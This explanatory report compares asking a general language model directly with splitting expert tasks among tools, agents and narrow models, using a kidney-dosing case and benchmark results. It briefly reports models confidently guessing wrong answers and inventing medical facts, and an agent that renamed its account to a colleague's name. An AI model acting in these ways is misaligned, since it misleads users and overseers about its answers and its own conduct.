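# Splitting expert tasks among tools, agents and narrow models, compared with asking a general language model directly

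## What is being compared?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that answers by producing one piece of text, or token, at a time. A general model is an LLM built for any subject rather than adapted to one field. Someone with a hard technical question can give a general model the whole question in one prompt, or break it into steps and give some of them to a calculator, a database, a smaller model trained for the job, or a second copy of the model with its own instructions. Studies comparing the two approaches disagree, partly because "splitting the task" covers several quite different arrangements.

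A dosing problem small enough to check by hand makes the differences visible. A man of 70 weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. (Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests weak kidneys.) He has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and already takes dronedarone for it. His doctor wants to add dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Someone has to read the record, compute how fast his kidneys clear creatinine, look up the dose band and check for interactions. The usual formula for the second step is Cockcroft-Gault:

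(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = (70 × 72) / (72 × 1.4) = 50 mL/min

The dose comes from the US label for dabigatran, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in June 2025. For atrial fibrillation with a clearance above 30 mL/min, the dose is 150 mg twice daily. If the clearance is 30 to 50 and the patient also takes dronedarone, the dose drops to 75 mg twice daily. The correct answer is therefore the lower dose, but the man's clearance is close to the upper cutoff. Anyone who misread his creatinine as 1.3 would get a clearance of about 54 and prescribe double the dose. If he needed dabigatran for a clot in a leg vein instead, a different row of the label would apply.

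Fifty is the correct output of the formula, but only a rough estimate of the man's kidney function. *Kidney function estimation equations* (Khader, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to 249 male hospital patients in 1976 and reports that it overestimates by 10 to 40% with current laboratory measurements. Drug labels still depend on it, according to *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026), which advises reading a result near a threshold as a range. *Indexing for body surface area when assessing kidney function* advises against using the formula for dosing at all.

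### From one prompt to several agents

Direct prompting means giving a general model the whole task in one prompt and taking its answer, with no tools. The model may reason step by step in its answer. Its context, the text it can see at one time, holds the patient's record, the question and whatever the model has written so far. The model has to recall the formula, the dose bands and the interaction with dronedarone from training, and it does the arithmetic as text. If it learned an outdated dose band, the context contains no information that would correct the error.

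With retrieval, a program searches a document collection, here a library of drug labels, and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. The dosing table no longer has to come from the model's training, but the model still has to interpret it correctly and calculate the dose. If the search returns the passage on leg clots for a patient being treated for something else, the prompt will contain a real dosing rule that doesn't apply to that patient.

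A tool is a program, database or instrument that a model can call and whose output it then reads. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs as text in an agreed format. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, calls a calculator in mid-sentence and gets back 0.29. For the man of 70, the model would send his age, weight and creatinine to a clearance calculator and get back 50.

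That exchange is a handoff, in which one part of a system passes a result or instruction to another. It can go wrong even when the tool works perfectly. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) trained a model to pull arithmetic problems out of ordinary questions and pass them to a calculator. Every error in their tests came from passing the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. When they trained the model only on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy fell to 15.6%.

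An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form, whose name is short for "reason and act". Each turn has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is text in which the model works out what it has and what it needs, and writing it changes nothing outside the context. The action is a tool call, and the observation is whatever the tool returns. All three are added to the context, so the model can use them in its next thought. In the dosing case, the model might first note that it needs a clearance, call the calculator and get 50. It could then note that 50 is in the band where other medicines affect the dose, look up dronedarone, and only then choose 75 mg.

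The main difference between an agent and an ordinary program is that nobody writes the agent's order of steps in advance. If the weight is missing from the latest note, an agent can search older notes for it. ChemCrow, a system that gave a general model a set of chemistry tools, uses the same loop. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on models for industrial 3D printing, still describes the loop in the terms used in 2022.

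A narrow model is trained or fine-tuned for a single task or field, and is usually much smaller than a general model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a small model on its own records to extract the current weight, the latest creatinine and the full list of medicines from notes where they are scattered and repeated. Such a model can answer alone or pass its output to a larger system. Karpas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a model fine-tuned for one task did better on it than a general model but lost versatility, and that keeping a separate large model for every task was impractical.

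A module is any separate part given one subtask, such as a tool, a narrow model, or an agent with its own instructions. Two or more agents with separate contexts that exchange messages make a multi-agent system. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or a plain program, assigns the subtasks and combines the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting the places where reasoning happens. One LLM running one sequential loop is a single agent, even if it calls many tools or reviews its own work. The paper sorts multi-agent systems by how the agents communicate. They may work alone and pool their outputs, report to an orchestrator, exchange messages directly with each other, or combine the last two arrangements.

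| Step | Direct prompting | Retrieval | One agent with tools | Agent plus narrow model | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | General model | General model | General model | Fine-tuned extraction model | Record agent |
| Compute clearance | General model, as text | General model, as text | Calculator, with inputs from the model | Calculator, with inputs from the extraction model | Dosing agent, with a calculator |
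| Find the dose band | General model, from training | General model, from a retrieved passage | General model, after searching the label | General model, after searching the label | Dosing agent, after searching the label |
| Check interactions | General model, from training | General model, from the passage if it covers them | Interaction database, at the model's request | Interaction database, at the model's request | Interaction agent, with a database |
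| Choose the next step | General model, within one answer | Developer's program, then the model | General model | General model | Orchestrator |

The last column has a pitfall. Under the label, dronedarone changes this man's dose only because his clearance is 50 or below. An interaction agent that receives his list of medicines but not his clearance cannot apply this rule, whereas a single agent would have both facts in its context.

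### What a module can add

When a system with modules scores higher than a directly prompted language model, the gain can have six sources: data the model lacks, exact computation, a predictor trained on other data, a fixed procedure, a separate context, or more computation. Most published comparisons change several of these at once.

Missing data is the clearest case. Karpas and colleagues separated facts that keep changing, such as exchange rates, from private facts, such as a company's client list. The man's creatinine is a private fact. A model could not learn it from any amount of general training, so a system with access to his record will beat one without it. That result provides little evidence about the value of splitting the task. A fairer test would include the record in both prompts.

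Exact computation is a different kind of gain, because a model can produce the right method for a sum and still get the answer wrong. Karpas and colleagues compared their own system with GPT-3, a general model from 2020, which added two-digit numbers correctly every time but got only 25.5% of four-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions right. Their system, trained on single-digit numbers and connected to a calculator, scored 100% on additions of up to nine digits. General models have improved enormously since then, so the size of that gap doesn't describe current ones. A calculator still always gives the same output for the same input, which a model generating text does not guarantee, but neither can correct a flaw in the Cockcroft-Gault formula.

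Unlike a search or a calculator, a trained predictor supplies estimates learned from data. Suppose a laboratory had measured dabigatran in the blood of thousands of patients and trained a small model to predict the level from age, weight and kidney function. Its predictions would carry information from those measurements that a general model may never have received as text. They would also contain errors, so the agent using them would need some indication of how reliable they are.

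Differences in procedure are easier to overlook. Dworakowska and colleagues propose a sequence for kidney dosing: establish the clinical context, estimate kidney function, review all medicines, check which measure of kidney function the drug label uses, adjust the dose, and monitor. A program can force every case through all of these steps, but a doctor could also type the same checklist into a single prompt. If the checklist produces the gain, the modules around it may be unnecessary. A study that gives the checklist only to the multi-agent system cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the modules.

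A separate context keeps irrelevant text away from the model making the decision. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that would otherwise carry more than 2,000 tokens of order history while diagnosing a technical fault. A second agent reads the history and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The same approach could help with a patient who has twenty years of notes, provided the summary keeps the relevant details.

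The approaches also differ in how much computation they use. An agent writes more text than a model answering directly, and several agents write more still. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Extra text can raise accuracy even without any module. Yao and colleagues ran one large model, PaLM-540B, on HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, a set of claims to check.

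| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| 21 such answers and a majority vote, no tools | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct agent with Wikipedia | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of agent and voting | 35.1 | 64.6 |

The agent scored 4.6 points higher on FEVER than a single answer did. Voting over 21 repeated answers gained 4.1 points without looking anything up, so access to Wikipedia may not account for all of the agent's gain. On HotpotQA, the agent did worse than a single unaided answer. Combinations of the agent and voting beat voting alone on both datasets, so the tool did contribute something. However, generating 21 answers and running the agent once take different amounts of computation, and the table doesn't show which is the better use of a given amount.

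A matched budget deals with that problem by giving each system the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens. An ablation removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. Yao and colleagues ran one on ReAct by removing the thoughts and keeping the actions, which lowered the score on HotpotQA to 25.7% and on FEVER to 58.9%. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, and attributed ReAct's performance there to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the test problems, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier multi-agent studies more broadly for comparing designs that used different prompts, tools or budgets.

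### Average accuracy and reliability

Average accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Reliability means being right across varied cases and on repeated runs of the same case, and a system can have high average accuracy without it. For example, two dosing systems might each be right for 90 patients in 100. One always fails on the same ten, who all take an interacting medicine, so a hospital can discover the pattern and send those patients to a pharmacist. The other fails on a different ten each time it is run, so the hospital doesn't know which answers to check.

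Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" somewhat more broadly and divide it into four properties. For the man of 70, consistency is whether a second run gives the same dose. Robustness is whether the dose stays the same when the request is reworded or a database times out. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. Safety is how much harm its errors do. Consistency alone is not enough, since a system can give the same wrong dose every time. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

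A correct final answer can also hide a bad step. A system that miscalculates the clearance as 45 will still recommend 75 mg here, but the same error could harm the next patient. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends assessing an agent's whole course of action as well as its result. Modules make this easier because each handoff leaves a record that someone can inspect. They also introduce failures that a single prompt does not have, such as the timeouts, malformed inputs and stale passages catalogued in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026).

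### Tools inside general models

Three papers introduced the main ideas within a year. In May 2022, Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs proposed MRKL, in which a trained router sends each question to a suitable module, or to the general model when none fits. ReAct, published that October, let the model itself choose, guided by a few worked examples in the prompt. Toolformer, published in February 2023, used training instead of prompting. Schick and colleagues had a model insert trial tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting text.

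Developers now build tool calling into general models. OpenAI's documentation shows GPT-6 Astra with web search, file search and calls to a customer's own functions. By default, OpenAI leaves it to the model whether to use a tool that the programmer has switched on. "A general model" in a 2026 study may therefore be a bare prompt or an agent with search and code, and this difference affects scores. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of results on the 2,500-question test of that name, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. With tools, the model could search the web, run code and work through up to 3 million tokens, so even this comparison of a model with itself changed the data, the computation and the token budget together.

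## Where do general models go wrong when asked directly?

A model asked directly can get the 70-year-old man's dose wrong in several ways. It might take an old creatinine from his notes, make a mistake in the division, recall a dose band from an earlier label, or fill a gap in its knowledge with a plausible figure. In each case, the doctor sees a dose and a confident explanation. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, see this as the central weakness of direct prompting for medical calculations. The model has to recall the rule, find the values, do the arithmetic and format the result in one stretch of text, so a small error in any step can make the answer wrong without showing where the error arose.

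The remedy depends on the cause. More reasoning may catch an error in the division, but it can't supply a label the model never read.

### Misread notation

Chemists often store molecules as lines of text called SMILES strings. The string for alanine, an amino acid, is `CC(N)C(=O)O`. Each letter stands for an atom, brackets enclose a side branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and the reader fills in most of the hydrogens. `OC(=O)C(N)C` is the same molecule written from the other end. Rings are harder to see. In `C1CCCCC1`, which is cyclohexane, the two 1s mean that the first and last carbons share a bond, although they are at opposite ends of the string. In a large molecule, dozens of characters can separate two bonded atoms. Similarly, a circuit netlist lists each component beside the labels of the points it joins, so a loop in the circuit doesn't appear as a loop in the file.

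Several research groups now test whether models can read such strings at all, separately from what they know about chemistry. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) includes tasks as basic as counting the atoms of a given element. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) has models rewrite a structure in a different notation and find the shortest path between parts of a molecule. It grades the rewritten structures using RDKit, a chemistry program that parses them by fixed rules.

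General models seem to go wrong on chemistry questions partly because they have trouble reading SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a model trained to translate between SMILES strings and explicit graphs of atoms and bonds substantially outperformed general models given a few worked examples in the prompt. The tests were parsing tasks such as counting rings and recognising groups of atoms.

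*ChemInsight* (2026), published in November, tested ten models on a new set of chemistry questions and scored their answers for scope and depth, averaging over eight answers per question. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 27.8% of the available points for scope and 10.7% for depth. The lowest scores were 11.6% for scope and 2.3% for depth. The questions test general chemical understanding, so the scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from notation. Google has released Gemini 4 models since Gemini 3 Pro.

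### Slips in long calculations

MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation, pairs patient notes with questions that require one of 55 clinical calculators. An answer from an equation counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value, while a points-based score must match exactly. The 5% margin is generous near a threshold. For the man of 70, any clearance from 47.5 to 52.5 would count as correct, even though the cutoff for his dose falls within that range.

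*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on MedCalc-Bench without a calculator, from very small ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The mean score was 43.9%. The best direct-prompting score on HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, was 34.8%, according to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026). An average that includes many weak models would not normally beat another leaderboard's top score, so the prompt, the grading and the version of the data probably matter a good deal. Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version in October 2026, and their best baseline with one worked example in the prompt reached 62.7%. Models may have improved at unaided calculation over the year, but we can't tell by how much from these three scores.

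Krohn-Grimberghe also tried to separate the causes, mainly by adding the calculator's specification (the formula or scoring table, with definitions and units) to the prompt. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, went from 51.9% to 81.5% on all 1,100 test cases. A related model, GLM-4.7, went from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Further instructions on extracting the values and doing the calculation changed the scores by only +0.5 and −1.5 points.

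Most failures in that test were therefore failures of memory. Some models recalled a superseded version of a formula, such as the 2009 equation for kidney function instead of the 2021 one. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5–13 to arithmetic and 3–5 to extracting values. This split is rough because both GLM models could run Python code, and GLM-4.6V may have done so without being told to, which would have hidden some of its arithmetic errors.

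The arithmetic errors came mostly from powers and logarithms of decimal numbers, where a model's result was often slightly off. Extraction errors often involved dates. When a note described several hospital visits, models sometimes took a value from the wrong visit.

People also make unit errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 mistakes in the benchmark's own calculators, including a conversion that multiplied where it should have divided. A misspelled variable name removed the liver-disease points from every patient with liver disease. Some answers that earlier studies marked wrong may therefore have been right.

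A calculator helps only if the model calls it. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models access to tools and patient databases and set them 118 vaguely worded tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 got 33.9% of the calculations right. The models tended to avoid the tools, and they also invented medical facts and made errors in computation.

### Damage to long documents

A model can also corrupt text that it only had to keep unchanged. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It has 310 work environments across 52 professional fields, including Python programming, crystallography, accounting and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks don't need.

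The researchers made every edit reversible so that they didn't have to write reference answers. In one environment, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense category. In a fresh session, it receives those files and instructions to merge them into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would return the original. Ten such round trips make 20 successive edits, and any difference in content from the starting document counts as damage.

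To score the damage, the team wrote a program for each field that splits a document into parts and compares them with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. None of the generic similarity measures the team tried, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained more than a quarter of the variation in these scores.

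By this measure, the 19 models had lost half the content on average after 20 edits. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, finished with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100.

Models did best with Python, where 17 of the 19 kept the documents intact. It was the only field in which most models reached 98 points, the researchers' threshold for being ready to do the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did comparatively well with database schemas, molecule files and records of chess games, and worse with recipes, fiction, earnings statements, music notation and textile patterns. The molecule result is compatible with models' trouble with SMILES strings, because a model can copy a structure faithfully without working out which atoms form a ring.

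About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. Within 20 edits, such a drop occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones tended to keep it but introduce errors, which a reader is less likely to notice. GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, finishing with 91.4 points on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

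Four OpenAI models did worse at this kind of work when Laban and colleagues put them in a ReAct-style loop with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Tools ought to have helped, because a model could use a short script to change three lines instead of writing out the whole file again.

| Model | No tools, after 2 edits | No tools, after 20 edits | With tools, after 2 edits | With tools, after 20 edits |
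|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 83.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 84.4 | 40.4 |

The researchers suggest two reasons. First, tool use lengthened the context. The models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per task and read two to five times as many input tokens, and language models tend to do worse as their context grows. Second, the team had deliberately excluded edits that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the remaining tasks required the model to understand the text as well as rearrange it. Models therefore often still did the risky step of writing out the new file themselves, and used the tool only to save it.

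The figures on tool use fit this account. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 used code for 45% and 39% of their edits and lost about 3 points when working with tools. GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1 used code for only 15% and 10% of theirs and lost 8 to 9 points. Four models are too few to show that running code caused the smaller losses, especially as the newer models are better at most tasks.

A tool built for the format might have helped more. A ledger program could reject a merge that dropped an entry or changed the total, whereas a file-writing tool saves whatever text it receives. The researchers describe their loop as basic and say a better-designed agent might get different results. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished with 14.7 points, against 71.5 for GPT 5.4 from March 2026, so the scores will probably date quickly.

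### Missing facts and local data

Sometimes neither the prompt nor the model's training contains what the task requires, though in the cases above either could in principle have done so. Private facts, such as the man's creatinine, are the clearest example. Recent facts can also be missing, because a model's training data stop at some date. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, so its training can't have included the June 2025 revision of the dabigatran label.

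Rare facts are easier to test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, written for the model-evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in health, law, business, software, science and the humanities, and models answer them without tools or documents. For example, models must give the heating value of a short ton of coal coke to one decimal place. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so the test measures knowledge of obscure facts much more than of new ones.

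The most accurate models in that study, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% of questions correctly. By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the revised test had dropped questions that had become too easy. This weakness has clearly shrunk, but Claude Fable 5.1 still failed to answer almost a third of the questions correctly.

Errors in predictions that depend on local data are harder to fix, because the answer may not be in any document. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with similar notes. Within a month, 12 patients return to the first hospital and 20 return to the second, which has no follow-up clinic. A general model that reads a single note and estimates a 16% chance of return will be wrong at both hospitals. It would need each hospital's past results, or a narrow model trained on them. NYU Langone's Lang1 models,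 for instance, learn from that health system's own records.

### Confident guessing

A missing fact does less harm when the model declines to answer. AA-Omniscience tests for this by telling each model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades every answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

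incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

When a general model fails to answer a question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis reports the share of these failures that are wrong answers. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers were false, because the rate excludes questions it answered correctly. The previous month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort settings and the Google models at high effort.

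To see what a user would experience, it helps to convert the rates into shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. If *c* is its share of correct answers, half of the rest are incorrect, so

*c* − 0.5 × (1 − *c*) = 0.48

which gives a *c* of about 0.65. For the two Google models, the published accuracy and hallucination rate are enough.

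| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets 17 more questions right than Gemini 4 Argon and 15 more wrong. An expert who can recognise a bad answer might accept the extra errors to get the extra correct answers. For a dose that nobody will check, Argon is the safer choice, because about 48 of every 50 definite answers it gives are correct. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is far too small a penalty for some medical uses.

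Guessing has fallen sharply in some model families, but newer models don't always guess less. On the earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88% and GPT-5 had 81%. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, while its successor had 59%. Carbon also guesses more than Argon, even though it knows more. Overconfidence affects tool use too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may ignore a tool it needs or call one unnecessarily.

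### Which failures can more reasoning fix?

More reasoning can help when the prompt and the model's training already contain what the answer requires. Otherwise, something has to come from outside.

| Failure | What more reasoning can do | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Misread notation | Trace the structure one atom or connection at a time | Nothing in principle, though a parser is more dependable |
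| Arithmetic or unit slip | Rework the sum and check the units | Nothing in principle, though a calculator is exact |
| Value from the wrong date | Reread the record and compare dates | Nothing, if the record is in the prompt |
| Damage to a document | Compare the new version with the old | Nothing in principle, though a format-specific check could catch what the model misses |
| Private, recent or rare fact | Very little | The record, document or database |
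| Prediction from local data | Very little | The data, or a narrow model trained on them |
| Confident guess | Prompt the model to decline | The missing fact, if the user needs an answer |

Warner and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets almost always raised scores on medical benchmarks. They also found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, so a long answer isn't a sign that the model is correct. For the tasks in the first four rows, a tool may still be worthwhile if it takes less work than pages of checking.

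Extra effort helps much less when a model lacks the facts. Moving Claude Fable 5.1 from the extra-high effort setting to the maximum raised its accuracy on AA-Omniscience from 67% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66% at extra-high effort and about 65% at the maximum. These settings are adjacent, so a larger change in effort might have more effect. But Krohn-Grimberghe's experiment also suggests that missing knowledge matters more than reasoning effort. Supplying the formula added about 30 points for GLM-4.6V, and further guidance on how to reason added half a point.

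## Why might splitting a task make it more reliable, and when would it not?

A calculator, a database or a narrow model can fix one step of a task. Whether the whole task then becomes more reliable depends on the other steps and on how the parts connect. Suppose that every step must be right for the answer to be right, and that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of success is then the product of the chances for the individual steps:

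P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small error rates become serious under this rule. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but 69 steps only half the time.

Imagine that a full review of the 70-year-old man's medicines takes eight steps. A general model gets five of them, such as finding his age and listing his medicines, right 98% of the time. It gets the clearance, the dose band and the interactions right only 80% of the time. With these made-up figures, its chance of getting everything right is

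0.98⁵ × 0.80³ = 0.90 × 0.51 = 0.46

Perfecting the five easy steps would raise this only to 0.51, while perfecting the three hard ones would raise it to 0.90.

### When does a module help?

A module helps only if the model calls it correctly, with the right inputs, and the module then returns the right answer. Let *c* be the chance of a correct call, *a* the module's accuracy when the call is correct, and *p* the model's own accuracy on the step. The module is worth using if

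*c* × *a* > *p*

Suppose the hospital has a module for each of the three hard steps, each 97% accurate, and the model calls each one correctly 95% of the time. Each hard step then succeeds 92% of the time (0.95 × 0.97), and the chance of a correct review rises from 46% to 71%.

The same module, which is right 92% of the time, would harm a step that the model already gets right 95% of the time. If the model were that accurate on all three hard steps, it would complete the review correctly 77% of the time on its own, and using the modules would lower that to 71%.

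So far, one agent has run the whole review, and every result has come back into its context. If a developer instead gives each of the eight steps to a separate agent, there are seven handoffs between agents. Each handoff can fail, for example if an agent leaves out the units or date of a measurement.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 0.98⁵ × 0.80³ | 0.46 |
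| Modules on the three hard steps | 0.98⁵ × 0.9215³ | 0.71 |
| Similar modules on all eight steps | 0.9215⁸ | 0.52 |
| Modules on the hard steps, seven handoffs at 0.97 | 0.98⁵ × 0.9215³ × 0.97⁷ | 0.57 |
| Modules on the hard steps, seven handoffs at 0.94 | 0.98⁵ × 0.9215³ × 0.94⁷ | 0.46 |

At a handoff reliability of about 0.94, the eight agents do no better than the single prompt.

### Noticing and repairing errors

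The product rule treats the first error as fatal. In practice, an agent might see that a clearance of 500 mL/min is impossible and redo the sum. If a check catches a share *d* of the errors in a step, and a second attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the step's reliability becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

Suppose a check catches half of the errors in a hard step and never rejects a correct result, and a retry works 80% of the time. Together they raise the step's success rate from 0.80 to 0.88. Doing this for all three hard steps raises the success rate of the whole review from 0.46 to 0.62 without any module.

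The break-even condition also changes if the model can detect a failed call and fall back on its own answer. For the step the model gets right 95% of the time, the module stops being harmful once the model detects at least 60% of the failed calls. Failures are easy to detect when a database returns an error message, but not when it returns a valid result for the wrong drug.

Agents can miss evidence of their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate the logs. The original fault appeared at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or action.

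The paper opens with a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The researchers studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

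### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

The product rule also assumes that a step is equally reliable wherever it occurs. Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord found that this fitted the available data well, but concluded in 2026 that the risk of failing in each minute probably falls as a task goes on.

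Average success rates at different task lengths can't show whether the risk of failure changes during a task, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of the tasks at each length carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average success rate is then 63% for 10-minute tasks and 47% for 20-minute tasks. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, the 20-minute rate would be 63% squared, or 39%. The actual rate is higher because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half, so the risk seems to fall with time even though it is constant within each task.

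Zhao therefore measured individual steps. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. So splitting a long task can help in a way the product rule leaves out, because a model may do the same step better when its prompt contains less.

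*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. For most models, the drop from short to long tasks was steeper than the product rule predicts. The paper's explanation, that agents persist in their early errors, can't by itself account for this, because the rule already counts a run as lost after one error. The early steps of longer tasks may also be harder. DeepSeek V3, for example, failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones.

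### Errors that several parts share

Errors at different steps are often correlated. If a model misreads the man's creatinine, it may also get the clearance, the dose band and the interactions wrong. Suppose the three hard steps always fail on the same 20% of patients. Each step is still right 80% of the time, but the general model now completes the review correctly 0.98⁵ × 0.80 = 72% of the time, slightly more often than the system with modules. A team that tested each step separately would expect the modules to add 25 percentage points, but they would not improve the result.

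Shared errors also weaken checking and voting. If three answers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always fail on the same questions.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

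Models' errors can overlap even more in an expert field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without tools on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since the vote gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, as much weight as the strongest.

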